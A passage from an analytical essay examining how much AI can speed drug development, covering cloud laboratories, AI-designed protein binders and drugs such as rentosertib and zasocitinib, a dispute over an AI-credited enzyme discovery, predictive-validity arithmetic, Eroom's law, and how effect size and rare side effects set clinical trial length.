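All of this requires enough laboratories. Ginkgo opened its cloud laboratory to outside researchers in March 2026, with prices starting at $39 per run, so a small group can now use robots without buying them. Hebenstreit and colleagues list drawbacks, including the difficulty of fixing problems remotely and less freedom to change direction partway through. Large facilities also take time to build. Ginkgo is due to supply a 97-robot laboratory, funded by the US Department of Energy, that should be running by 2030. Millions of AI researchers would need far more machines than that, and building them would add to the lag.

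### From target to drug candidate

Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to discover drugs, reports that it took 18 months to get from the start of discovery to a candidate drug for pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. The drug, rentosertib, has since entered trials in patients. Hebenstreit and colleagues compare the 18 months with "at least 5–6 years" for conventional research and conclude that AI made the work more than three times faster.

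They took the two figures from different publications, which may not have measured to the same endpoint. Their baseline matches ITIF's estimate of five to six years, which runs until a drug is ready to enter trials and includes the animal safety tests. Insilico stopped counting when it had a candidate, before the final safety tests. If those tests took another year, the comparable total would be 2.5 years and the speedup about 2.2-fold.

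The 18-month figure also comes from a single project, which the company had good reason to publicise, and nobody developed the same drug without AI in parallel. A fair test would fix the start and end points beforehand, include the projects the company abandoned, and compare the company's projects with similar ones elsewhere. Industry reports cited by Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate a smaller saving, of 25 to 50 percent of the time and cost of the work before trials.

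The table applies these figures to the 16-year path from idea to approval, assuming the 10.5 years of trials and review stay the same.

| Saving on the work before trials | Years before trials | Years from idea to approval | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 16 | 1 |
| 25 percent | 4.1 | 14.6 | 1.09 |
| 50 percent | 2.75 | 13.25 | 1.21 |
| All of it done in 18 months | 1.5 | 12 | 1.33 |

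Even on the most generous reading of Insilico's claim, a drug would arrive four years sooner, a third faster overall.

AI can shorten some steps in the early work much more. One is designing protein binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target, as many modern medicines do. Designing one from scratch has usually taken months per target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. In one set-up, Anthropic gave its models 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of processor time, equal to about 260 powerful chips running nonstop. The models, working without help, chose where on each target the binder should attach, ran existing design programs and screened the results.

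Many of the designs worked in laboratory tests, though eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports weak results against one synthetic test protein. The 48 hours cover only the design. Someone still has to make each protein and measure how well it binds, and the usual "months" probably include several rounds of making and testing. Adaptyv Bio, the laboratory that tested the proteins, expects that in the next phase an AI system will send designs to an automated laboratory and learn from the measurements.

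### The enzyme dispute

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had discovered a new biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. A repeating DNA pattern next to the enzyme's gene resembles part of CRISPR, so Amodei suggested that the system could be a new way to edit genes. About 950 AI agents found the system in 21 hours. Anthropic said the same analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks to months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

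Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He first came across them in 2022, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), and a 2023 patent filing that names him as a co-inventor included them. His group had not yet published its findings, but it had used Claude for years, and he had shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about the enzymes with Claude.

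Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, there is no established evidence that the company used his work. Mestre told CNN that he could not prove it, and that he now thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

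Anthropic's scientists told the agents what kind of enzyme to look for and gave them five examples. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, but claimed credit for noticing the pattern beside it. Mestre says his group had noticed the pattern more than a year before.

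The four years and the 21 hours cover different work, so their ratio of about 1,700 does not measure the speedup. The 21 hours exclude the time people spent preparing the search and checking its result. The four years include a patent filing, a dissertation and much of the follow-up work, although Mestre had found the enzymes near the beginning. He had also used Claude to write code and drafts for most of that time, so the four years are a poor measure of how fast science moves without AI.

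Anthropic's comparison of 21 hours with weeks to months is closer to like for like, but it is the company's own estimate, and much of the gain came from running agents in parallel. If all 950 agents ran throughout, they worked about 20,000 hours in total, or ten years of full-time work for one person.

The benefit to medicine depends on how much earlier the world learned about the enzymes than it otherwise would have. That may be only months, since Mestre's group already had a draft manuscript. The episode could also slow some research. Mestre is moving his projects to other companies' models, and Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate to share unpublished results with AI tools.

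The enzymes' function is still unknown, and nobody has shown that they can edit genes. Finding out will take ordinary laboratory work, which Anthropic's scientists have only begun. Gustavo Sudre, who works on AI and brain imaging at King's College London, told CNN that most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge. Robots could eventually do some of this laboratory work, but Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, doubts that they are close to handling the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

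## Whether a promising drug works in people

In two days, Anthropic's models could design a protein that sticks to its target, but a medicine must also reach the right tissue in sufficient amounts, leave other proteins alone, cause only tolerable side effects and change the course of the disease. Shaywitz (2026) points out in *AI in Drug R&D* that public databases list more than a million molecules that act on some biological target, while marketed drugs number in the thousands. Only about one in 13 drugs that enter trials is approved, so choosing better candidates could speed up medicine more than making many more of them.

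### Why most drugs fail

Drugs that fail in people usually fail because they don't help enough. *Sources & Evidence*, the newsletter Deep Phenotype's companion to an essay by Daphne Koller, founder of the drug-discovery company insitro, collects the main studies. In one of these, Hwang and colleagues followed 640 new drugs that entered late-stage trials between 1998 and 2008, and 54 percent failed. Lack of benefit accounted for 57 percent of the failures, safety problems for 17 percent, and commercial decisions or lack of money for 22 percent.

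A promising drug can fail in people because it hits its target but the target doesn't drive the disease, because too little of it reaches the diseased tissue at a dose patients can tolerate, or because the trial enrols too few patients to show a real benefit. Researchers have not measured how failures divide between these causes, but AstraZeneca's experience suggests that wrong targets matter most once a company has dealt with the other causes. After the company began to check more strictly that the target mattered, that the drug reached it and that trials enrolled the right patients, the share of its candidates that completed Phase III rose from 4 percent in 2005–2010 to 19 percent in 2012–2016. Its scientists judged that mistaken ideas about the disease were then the main remaining cause of failure.

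In 1991, about 40 percent of abandoned drugs failed because the body absorbed them badly or cleared them too quickly. By 2000 the share had fallen to about 10 percent, because companies had started running cheap laboratory tests for these problems early on. The tests worked because they predicted what would happen in the human body, but for most diseases researchers have no equally good test of whether a drug will help.

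Mouse models of Alzheimer's disease are especially poor. Mice do not naturally develop the protein clumps found in patients' brains, partly because their version of the protein differs from the human one at three positions. Researchers have bred more than 100 strains with altered genes, but the two most widely used reproduce only about 30 percent of the protein changes in human patients. Further alterations raise that to about 42 percent. A drug can therefore help these mice by correcting a problem that matters little in people.

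### Predictive validity

Predictive validity is how well a result in cells, animals or a computer model predicts the result in people. Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, and Jim Bosley argued in a 2016 paper that small gains in predictive validity can outweigh very large gains in the number of drug candidates.

A simple version of the argument gives each candidate two scores, one from the laboratory model and one for how much it would really help patients. The correlation between the two, r, runs from 0 for a useless model to 1 for a perfect one. If both scores follow a bell curve, and a company takes the top laboratory scorer of N candidates into trials, then

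expected benefit = r × m(N)

where m(N) is the average top score among N candidates, measured in standard deviations. It is 3.24 for a thousand candidates, 3.85 for ten thousand and 4.38 for a hundred thousand. An expected benefit of 0 means that the chosen drug is no better than the average candidate, and 2 means that it is better than about 98 percent of them.

| Candidates tested | r = 0.5 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.7 |
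|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.94 | 2.27 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 2.31 | 2.70 |
| 100,000 | 2.19 | 2.63 | 3.07 |

Raising the correlation r from 0.5 to 0.6 does as much good as testing ten times as many candidates, and raising it to 0.7 does more good than testing a hundred times as many. Extra candidates help so little because the best of 10,000 scores only slightly higher than the best of 1,000, and much of a high score on a weak model is luck. Scannell and Bosley reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which raising the correlation by 0.1 could offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates.

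If AI only supplies ten times as many candidates of the same kind, the expected benefit of the chosen drug rises by 19 percent. If AI makes predictions about people even slightly more accurate, the gain is at least as large, and the two gains multiply. But companies rarely know how accurate their models are. To measure that accuracy properly, they would need human results for many candidates, including those that did badly in the laboratory, which nobody gives to patients.

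### Eroom's law

In 2012 Scannell and his colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. At that rate, research spending per new drug rises about a hundredfold in sixty years. They called the decline Eroom's law. Eroom is Moore spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a computer chip.

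Research tools improved enormously over the same period. The cost of reading DNA collapsed, yet the number of new drugs approved each year still hovers around 50, according to The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by an investor in young biotechnology companies. Scannell and his colleagues suggested four causes in 2012:

- New drugs have to beat good older ones, many of which are now cheap.
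- Regulators add requirements after safety scandals and seldom remove them.
- Companies with plenty of money added staff and projects without enough control over the results.
- Researchers overestimated how far mass screening of molecules against single targets would improve the odds in patients.

Scannell and Bosley later proposed another cause. They argued that diseases with good laboratory models get effective drugs, and research then moves on to diseases with poor ones. Other analysts, including Teslo, mainly blame the rising cost of trials. A 2024 report for the US health department estimated that trials account for about 68 percent of what companies spend directly on a drug, and the work before trials for 7 percent. George Yancopoulos said that trials cost about $10,000 per patient when he co-founded the drug company Regeneron in 1988, and can now cost as much as $500,000.

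What to expect from AI depends on which explanation is right. Making discovery free would save only that 7 percent if companies went on testing the same drugs. Better predictions could save much more, because most of the drugs that companies pay to test in people fail.

Eroom's law also describes an average, and some approaches have done much better. The Century of Biology points out that biologics (medicines made by living cells, such as antibodies) succeed about twice as often as conventional small molecules. Without such advances, the decline might have been steeper. Still, if AI reverses the trend, it will have done what gene sequencing, engineered proteins and automated screening did not.

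### Where better prediction would help most

In August 2026 Andreas Bender, with Scannell, Shaywitz and others, published an assessment of AI in drug research in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. They called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited" (reported in Primack and Rychlewski, *AI is not yet driving drug development*, 2026). According to Shaywitz, the team modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and probability of success across drug development, and found that improving success in trials, especially around Phase II, helped most.

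The pass rates for 2011 to 2020 help explain this. If every drug that entered Phase II passed it and nothing else changed, approvals would rise 3.4-fold. The same change would raise approvals 1.9-fold in Phase I, 1.7-fold in Phase III and 1.1-fold at the regulator. A failure in Phase II is also expensive, because the company has already paid for the laboratory work and two rounds of trials. Even an AI that only predicted which drugs would fail, without finding better ones, would free money and patients for other trials.

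A higher success rate alone probably cannot deliver a tenfold speedup. About 7.9 percent of drugs entering trials are now approved, so getting ten times as many approvals from the same number of drugs would require a success rate of 79 percent. Wong and colleagues, who analysed more than 21,000 compounds, estimated a higher current rate of 13.8 percent. At that rate, approvals would rise only about sevenfold even if every drug succeeded. A larger gain would also require more drugs in trials, or drugs that each do much more good.

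Most AI work, however, goes into finding molecules that bind to targets, because researchers have plenty of data there and can state the problem clearly. Bender and his colleagues object that much of this data is a poor guide to what happens in patients. A result from one cell type at one dose may not hold in another cell type or at another dose, and the same experiment can give a different result in another laboratory. Pooling many datasets can therefore combine numbers that only look comparable. Precise measurements also don't make up for using a poor stand-in for the disease.

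AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had two big advantages. Its developers could train it on structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and proteins fold by the same physics in every species. Koller argues that human-specific biology, such as how brain diseases progress, offers neither advantage.

Bender and his colleagues also criticise how researchers judge their models. Two models can have the same overall accuracy even if one is better at picking the few compounds worth pursuing and the other is better at rejecting dangerous ones. A drug company needs to know whether a model improves a particular decision, such as which compound to advance or which project to stop.

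A disappointing impact by 2026 is partly to be expected, since a drug designed with the best tools of 2024 could hardly have finished Phase II by then. But Bender and his colleagues note that many AI advocates promised much shorter timelines.

### The record of AI-designed drugs

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues made the first systematic count of how molecules discovered with AI perform in clinical trials. About 80 to 90 percent passed Phase I, compared with a historical 40 to 65 percent, according to Dubach's *AI can now design drugs in seconds*. Only about 40 percent succeeded in Phase II, which IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services to drug makers, describes as comparable to the industry's historical average. This difference makes sense because designers can predict much of a molecule's safety from its chemistry, but not whether acting on its target will help patients.

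The Phase II figure is based on few drugs. If four of ten drugs succeeded, for example, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

A more recent comparison is more favourable. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a Phase II pass rate of 45 percent for biotechnology companies built around AI, against 29 percent for the whole industry. If that difference is real, these companies would get about 55 percent more drugs through Phase II from the same number tested. But the data are limited, and the companies may have chosen easier diseases or better-known targets. Even in a fair comparison, researchers would need about 67 completed Phase II trials to have an 80 percent chance of telling a true rate of 45 percent from one of 29 percent.

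Many trial results for AI-enabled drugs may take years to arrive. In March 2026 researchers counted 129 candidates at 69 companies, up from about 117 eight months earlier, and most were still at an early stage, according to CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic*. Drug design has become faster. Novo Nordisk says AI cut the rounds of designing and testing a molecule from about eight to three, and the time per round from eight weeks to four, which would shorten the process from 64 weeks to 12. Waqas Haque, an oncology fellow at the University of Chicago who helped with the count, said he did not know whether AI drugs would succeed more often.

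The AI-designed drug closest to approval in the United States is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, an immune disease that causes scaly skin patches. In two Phase III trials, 33.4 and 25.2 percent of patients taking it had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 1 percent on placebo and 3 to 4 percent on an older pill (Fierce Biotech, *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data*, 2026). It then beat a newer rival, Sotyktu, by more than 2.5 to one in a direct comparison (BioSpace, *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*). Takeda, the Japanese company that owns the drug, expects the FDA to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

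These are excellent results, but Sotyktu blocks the same protein, so researchers already knew that the target mattered. Zasocitinib is good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule for a known target, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can find new targets. Whether it counts as an AI drug is also disputed, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

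Other candidates have done worse. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reported that Recursion, one of the first companies to build its research around AI, tested a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels and found it safe but saw little evidence that it worked. According to IntuitionLabs, Schrödinger, which designs drugs by computer, stopped work on its candidate SGR-2921 in August 2025 after the treatment contributed to two deaths.

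The FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug by October 2026, but China may have approved one. The Russian news site Москва 24, in *В Китае одобрили первое лекарство, разработанное с помощью ИИ* (2026), reported in September that Chinese regulators had approved the country's first drug developed with AI, which came from a university and its partners. Such approvals are hard to compare because there is no agreement on how much of the work AI must do for a drug to count.

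AI can also help a treatment work without designing a conventional drug. In a Phase III trial by Merck and Moderna, AI chooses the targets in each cancer patient's tumour. Primack and Rychlewski call this perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, though it has more to do with decisions about individual patients than with developing new drugs.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, the lung-scarring drug that Insilico Medicine brought to the candidate stage in 18 months, is a harder test of AI than zasocitinib. Insilico used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, as well as to design the molecule. The lead investigator of the drug's latest trial says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

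The results of its Phase IIa trial, a small, early type of Phase II trial, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. The trial included 71 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which is lung scarring with no known cause. Seventeen received a placebo and 54 received one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath.

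AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 ml (95 percent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 ml) in the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose, 60 mg, as a single dose. In the placebo group it fell by 20.3 ml (95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 116.1 ml to a rise of 75.6 ml). The average gain was larger than the roughly 80 ml that *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives as the smallest change that matters to patients.

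The two groups differed by about 119 ml. A rough calculation from their separate intervals gives a range for the true difference from a loss of 11 ml to a gain of 248 ml, which just includes no effect. The result also comes from the most promising of three dose groups, so it is more likely to be high by chance. Patients could keep taking their usual medicines, and with so few in each group, differences in those medicines could have affected the averages.

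Seven of the 18 patients on 60 mg once a day had a serious adverse event, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. These counts include events during treatment from any cause, and they are too small to show that the drug was responsible. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

A trial like this can justify a larger one, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first Phase III patient in September. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the study will follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals for a year and compare how fast their lung capacity declines. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase III if all goes well, which means late 2029 at the earliest.

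If rentosertib works, it will be the first strong evidence that AI can find a new target that matters in patients. That one success would not show how often AI can do so, because on average 58 percent of drugs that enter Phase III pass it, and any estimate would also have to include the other AI-chosen targets that failed.

### Genetics, organoids and virtual cells

Optimists hope to replace much of this trial and error with better predictions. Human genetics already improves these predictions. If people who inherit a weakened version of a gene rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the gene's protein may prevent or treat it. Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs with this kind of genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials as drugs without it, according to Deep Phenotype.

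Companies already get much of the benefit of genetic support. About two thirds of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2021 had it. If supported drugs succeed 2.6 times as often, roughly 44 percent of the drugs entering trials would have had genetic support. Raising that share to 100 percent would multiply the average success rate by about 1.5. The estimate is rough because the two studies defined genetic support differently, and better genetic data could make a larger gain possible. Many diseases also lack a clear genetic signal, and a variant that protects someone from birth doesn't prove that a drug will help after the disease has begun.

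AI researchers could also study targets that companies neglect. About a quarter of the roughly 13,600 drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets, and the number of new targets entering development each year had fallen from around 100 before the pandemic to 30. Cheap expert labour could find good evidence for many neglected targets, but companies also favour familiar ones because failures are so expensive.

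Organoids, small pieces of human tissue that researchers grow from stem cells or patients' own cells, avoid the differences between mice and people. Organ chips also use human cells, and keep them under a flow of liquid that imitates blood. In 2022 Ewart and colleagues tested a liver chip on 27 drugs whose effects on patients they already knew. The chip flagged 87 percent of the drugs that had damaged patients' livers and none of the safe ones. That is a real gain in predictive validity, but the company that makes the chip ran the test, and liver damage is easier to predict than whether a drug will slow dementia.

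The most ambitious idea is the virtual cell, a computer model that predicts how a cell's gene activity will change when a drug or genetic alteration disturbs it. If such a model were accurate, an AI could use it to simulate millions of treatments without lab experiments. The largest training set so far, for State, a model from the Arc Institute in California, includes data from about 170 million undisturbed cells and more than 100 million disturbed ones.

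Larger models have not always made better predictions. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Methods*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared seven deep-learning models with very simple methods. In one test, the task was to predict the effects of altering two genes at once, and adding together the known effects of altering each gene alone gave smaller errors than any of the seven models. In another test, on genes that were not altered in the training data, no model consistently did better than predicting the average response to all the alterations in that data.

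Those results come from models built before the largest datasets existed. The Arc Institute reported that State distinguished the effects of different alterations better than earlier models and simple methods. The company Xaira reports that its newer model, X-Cell, can make predictions for human immune cells that were not in its training data. Both developers ran their own tests, which measured success in cells and do not show that a model can pick drugs that help patients.

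The amount of data needed is also very large. Deep Phenotype estimates that switching off each of about 19,400 human genes once in each of several hundred cell types would take roughly ten million experiments. Covering pairs of genes would take at least ten billion. The paper puts existing data about a thousandfold short even for single genes, but the gap looks smaller than that. Xaira's 2026 dataset covers sixteen kinds of cell, and if it includes nearly every gene in each, it already has around 300,000 of the ten million combinations, about 3 percent. The remaining thirtyfold gap could close within a few years if companies keep expanding their datasets at the recent pace, but the ten million experiments don't account for dose, timing or disease.

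### Learning from people

Koller thinks the main obstacle is that nobody understands human disease well enough for even a very clever AI to find cures in existing data. She compares the industry to a locksmith who has become very good at making keys but often makes them for the wrong locks. She argues that AI improves fastest when it gets quick, cheap and accurate feedback. A programmer learns within seconds whether code runs, but a company may wait years to learn whether a drug slows dementia.

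Amodei could reply that a more capable AI would get more from existing data, and there is some support for this. Papers described the need for a second signal in CAR-T cells long before researchers built it into a treatment, and genetic databases hold evidence on many genes that no company has pursued. Drug companies also have the results of thousands of failed trials, many of them unpublished, which could show where laboratory models went wrong. But better analysis can't replace measurements that nobody has made, and for diseases such as Alzheimer's the missing measurements may matter most.

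Researchers also need human data to confirm that a new model is better. In the example above, raising the correlation between laboratory and human results from 0.5 to 0.6 helped as much as testing ten times as many candidates. Researchers would need laboratory scores and human results for about 380 drugs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement. They would need fewer if both models scored the same drugs, but still far more than the number of AI-designed drugs that have finished Phase II. So an AI could build a much better model, and it could still take years to collect enough data to prove it.

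Biomarkers could shorten the wait. A biomarker, such as a protein in the blood that falls when a treatment is working, might show within weeks whether a drug does what its designers intended. Shaywitz, who worked on biomarkers at the drug company Merck, warns that researchers first have to show that a biomarker predicts the later outcome, by measuring both in many patients. He found it hard to persuade colleagues to stop a project because of a biomarker, and says that convincing a regulator to accept one as proof of benefit is much harder.

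Companies also have little reason to pay for this work. A firm that invents a molecule can patent it and keep most of the profit, but a better model of a disease may help its competitors as much as itself. Scannell has long made this point, and Bender and his colleagues suggest that a single organisation may be unable or unwilling to build some of the datasets. Governments, charities and groups of companies could pay for them jointly. Even then, collecting the data would take time, because patients would have to take a drug and wait for it to work before their results could be used to train the AI.

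## Clinical trials

By BIO's averages, a drug's three phases of trials take about 9.2 years, more than half of the 16-year path from idea to approval. Amodei has suggested that trials might take one year with better drugs. Whether that is plausible depends on what takes up the time in a trial and which parts a better drug or a better-run trial would shorten.

### Where the time goes

A trial begins with start-up, in which the company writes a protocol (the plan that fixes who may take part and what staff will measure), signs contracts with hospitals and gets permission from regulators and ethics committees. Hospitals then begin recruitment, looking for patients who qualify and agree to join. During follow-up, staff wait for the drug to act and the outcome to appear. In the final stage, analysis, staff check the records, find out who received the drug and calculate the result.

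The table gives a rough, illustrative breakdown of a 40-month Phase III trial, which is close to BIO's average length of 3.3 years. Real trials vary widely.

| Part of the trial | Illustrative length | What sets the length |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 6 months | Contracts, permissions and staff training at each hospital |
| Recruitment | 18 months | How many patients qualify and how many hospitals look for them |
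| Follow-up after the last patient joins | 12 months | How fast the disease and the drug act |
| Analysis | 4 months | Checking records and calculating results |

If AI halved everything except the follow-up, this trial would take 26 months, a 1.5-fold speedup. If start-up, recruitment and analysis took no time at all, the trial would still last 12 months, a 3.3-fold speedup.

Companies also lose time between trials while they study the results, raise money and plan the next phase. AI could shorten some of that planning, but a small company may still have to wait for investors.

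### What AI tools have shortened

Recruitment has the most obvious room for improvement. About 80 to 85 percent of trials miss their first recruitment deadline, and nearly 30 percent of the hospitals and clinics that sign up never enrol a patient, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *AI Moves Patient Recruitment from Trial Bottleneck to Competitive Edge* (2026).

Part of recruiting patients for a trial is reading medical records to see who qualifies. A protocol can list dozens of requirements, such as a certain stage of disease or no recent use of another drug. A language model can compare a record with each requirement and flag likely matches for a nurse or doctor to check. Jin and colleagues describe such a program in *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (2024). In a small test, it cut the time medical staff spent on screening by about 43 percent.

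Saving staff time shortens the trial only if a lack of staff time was holding up recruitment. If slow reading of records accounts for a tenth of the 18 months, cutting that part by 43 percent would save about three weeks. The gain would be larger if the program read every record in a hospital and found patients nobody would otherwise have considered, but those patients would still have to agree to take part and keep coming back for visits.

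The American Hospital Association's *How AI Is Transforming Clinical Trials* (2025) reports that more than half of the companies examined by the research firm CB Insights were applying AI to recruitment or protocol design. Clinical Research News' *SCOPE 2026* (2026) describes one product that summarises each candidate's eligibility and removes duplicates and spam, and another that aims to automate the planning of whole studies. These are mostly vendors' descriptions of their own products, and they are much better evidence of interest in the tools than of time saved in trials.

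Some reports of faster trials are actually about laboratory work. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* opens with the claim that AI is speeding clinical trials, but its example is the time Insilico needed to get from the start of a project to a candidate molecule, before any testing in patients. That took 12 to 18 months, compared with a typical 2.5 to 4 years.

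The clearest gains so far are in paperwork. The law firm A&O Shearman's *AI In Life Sciences* (2026), which draws on a panel of biotechnology executives and investors, credits AI with cutting the time it takes to prepare trials and regulatory documents. The firm thinks these gains are unlikely to transform the industry on their own. In the 40-month trial above, they would mainly shorten the ten months of start-up and analysis.

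Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, told the Financial Times that within a decade AI could cut the average drug development time from 12 years to about eight, according to Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*. He also hoped it could raise the share of drugs entering trials that win approval from 8 to 12 percent. Together, these changes would produce 50 percent more approved drugs from the same number of candidates, arriving about four years sooner on average.

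### Whether a better drug makes a faster trial

Amodei expects better drugs to shorten trials, and Teslo objects that a drug's chance of success doesn't determine how long its trial takes. Trial statistics offer a way to test both claims. Many large trials count events, such as heart attacks or deaths, in patients who receive the drug and in a control group who don't. The hazard ratio (HR) is the rate of events in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group. A drug with an HR of 0.8 prevents a fifth of the events, and one with an HR of 0.5 prevents half.

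Chance also makes the two groups differ, so researchers need enough events to tell a real effect from luck. With two groups of equal size and d events in total, the natural logarithm of the measured HR has a standard error (its typical random error) of about 2/√d. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent risk of declaring a useless drug effective, and many want a 90 percent chance of detecting one that works. To meet both conditions, the true effect has to be 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors away from zero. Solving for d gives

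d = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln HR)²

The next table assumes that events occur at a combined rate of 200 a year in the two groups.

| Hazard ratio | Share of events the drug prevents | Events needed | Time at 200 events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 3,783 | 19 years |
| 0.8 | 20% | 844 | 4.2 years |
| 0.7 | 30% | 331 | 20 months |
| 0.5 | 50% | 88 | 5 months |

Teslo is right that certainty about a drug's effect doesn't shorten its trial. Even if everyone correctly expects a drug to have a hazard ratio of 0.8, the trial still needs 844 events to prove it. But the argument about success and speed leaves out the size of the effect. A trial of a drug that prevents half of the events needs to record about a tenth as many as a trial of one that prevents a fifth. If AI produces drugs with much larger effects, Amodei is right that trials will get shorter. If AI only makes it more likely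 that a drug has the modest effect typical of today's successes, companies will run fewer failed trials, but the successful ones will take as long as before.

Five months is a slight underestimate, because a strong drug prevents events in its own group and the total builds up more slowly. If 200 events a year would occur when nobody receives a working drug, an HR of 0.5 cuts that to 150, and the 88 events take seven months. The weaker drug would need 4.7 years to reach its required number of events. The stronger drug still gets there eight times faster, but both trials also need time for start-up, recruitment and analysis.

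A company can also finish a trial sooner by enrolling more people. If 2 percent of untreated patients have an event each year, a trial of the weaker drug would need about 47,000 patients to reach 844 events in one year, while a trial of the stronger drug would need about 5,900 to reach 88. Trials of drugs with large effects therefore need fewer patients as well as less time, which matters when many companies are recruiting the same patients.

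Better medicine makes later trials slower, though. Doctors can't ethically withhold a good existing treatment from the control group, so a new heart drug has to be tested in people who already take the old ones. If existing drugs have halved the rate of heart attacks, a trial of the same size takes twice as long to record the same number. Successful AI-designed drugs would therefore make the next generation slower to test, unless the newer drugs still had large effects when added to the older ones.

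It is too early to tell whether AI produces larger effects in general. According to Santoro (2026) in ProMarket, 2026 is the first year in which a meaningful number of AI-designed drugs reach Phase III. Zasocitinib's results are encouraging, but psoriasis treatments are easy to assess quickly because doctors can see the results on the skin.

### Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine

The COVID-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech shows how fast trials can go. The companies began testing it in people in April 2020 and started the main trial on July 27. They enrolled about 44,000 people at some 150 sites and gave half of them a placebo. On November 9 they announced early results from 94 cases of COVID-19. By November 18 they had counted 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group, so the vaccine prevented about 95 percent of cases. The FDA authorised emergency use on December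 11, less than eight months after the first injection.

The vaccine's large effect helped, but the companies did not know in advance how well it would work, so they planned the trial around 164 cases. They assumed that it would prevent 60 percent of cases and wanted to show that it prevented more than 30 percent. The cases came quickly because the trial ran during a pandemic wave, and people in the placebo group fell ill at a rate of about 7 percent a year. If the disease had been ten times rarer, the same trial would have needed roughly ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long.

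COVID-19 develops within days of infection, so researchers didn't have to wait years to learn whether a vaccine prevented it. Volunteers and hospitals were easy to find because so many people wanted to know whether the vaccines worked. Vaccine companies overlapped the trial phases and made doses before they had results, which is expensive if the vaccine fails.

The case supports Amodei's claim that trials can take less than a year. But the speed depended on a fast-spreading infection and on an emergency in which governments, hospitals and volunteers gave one problem priority. An AI could design an equally good vaccine for a rare disease, but the trial would still have to run until enough people caught the disease.

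Safety checks also partly determined the timeline. The FDA had asked for at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half of the participants. The companies knew by November 9 that the vaccine worked well, but they waited for those data before applying for authorisation on November 20.

### What a strong effect does not shorten

A few patients are enough to show a strong drug's benefit, but finding rare harms takes many. If a drug causes a side effect in one person in 1,000, the chance that none of n treated people has it is 0.999ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when n is about 3,000, so researchers need to treat about that many people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case.

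If 40 percent of patients with a particular cancer got worse within a year, a trial of about 300 patients could prove the benefit of a drug with a hazard ratio of 0.5 in that time. Of those patients, 150 would receive the drug, and the chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 side effect in that group would be 14 percent.

Seeing one case of an illness is also much easier than knowing that the drug caused it. If the illness affects one in 1,000 untreated people and the drug doubles the risk, a trial would need about 31,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, and no company runs a trial that large for an ordinary drug.

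Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine trial was one of the largest ever, with about 22,000 people receiving the vaccine, but it did not detect a rare risk of heart inflammation. This side effect, which mostly affected young men after the second dose, was identified only in 2021, when millions of people had been vaccinated. In the United States, the rate among 16- and 17-year-old boys was about one in 10,000 second doses.

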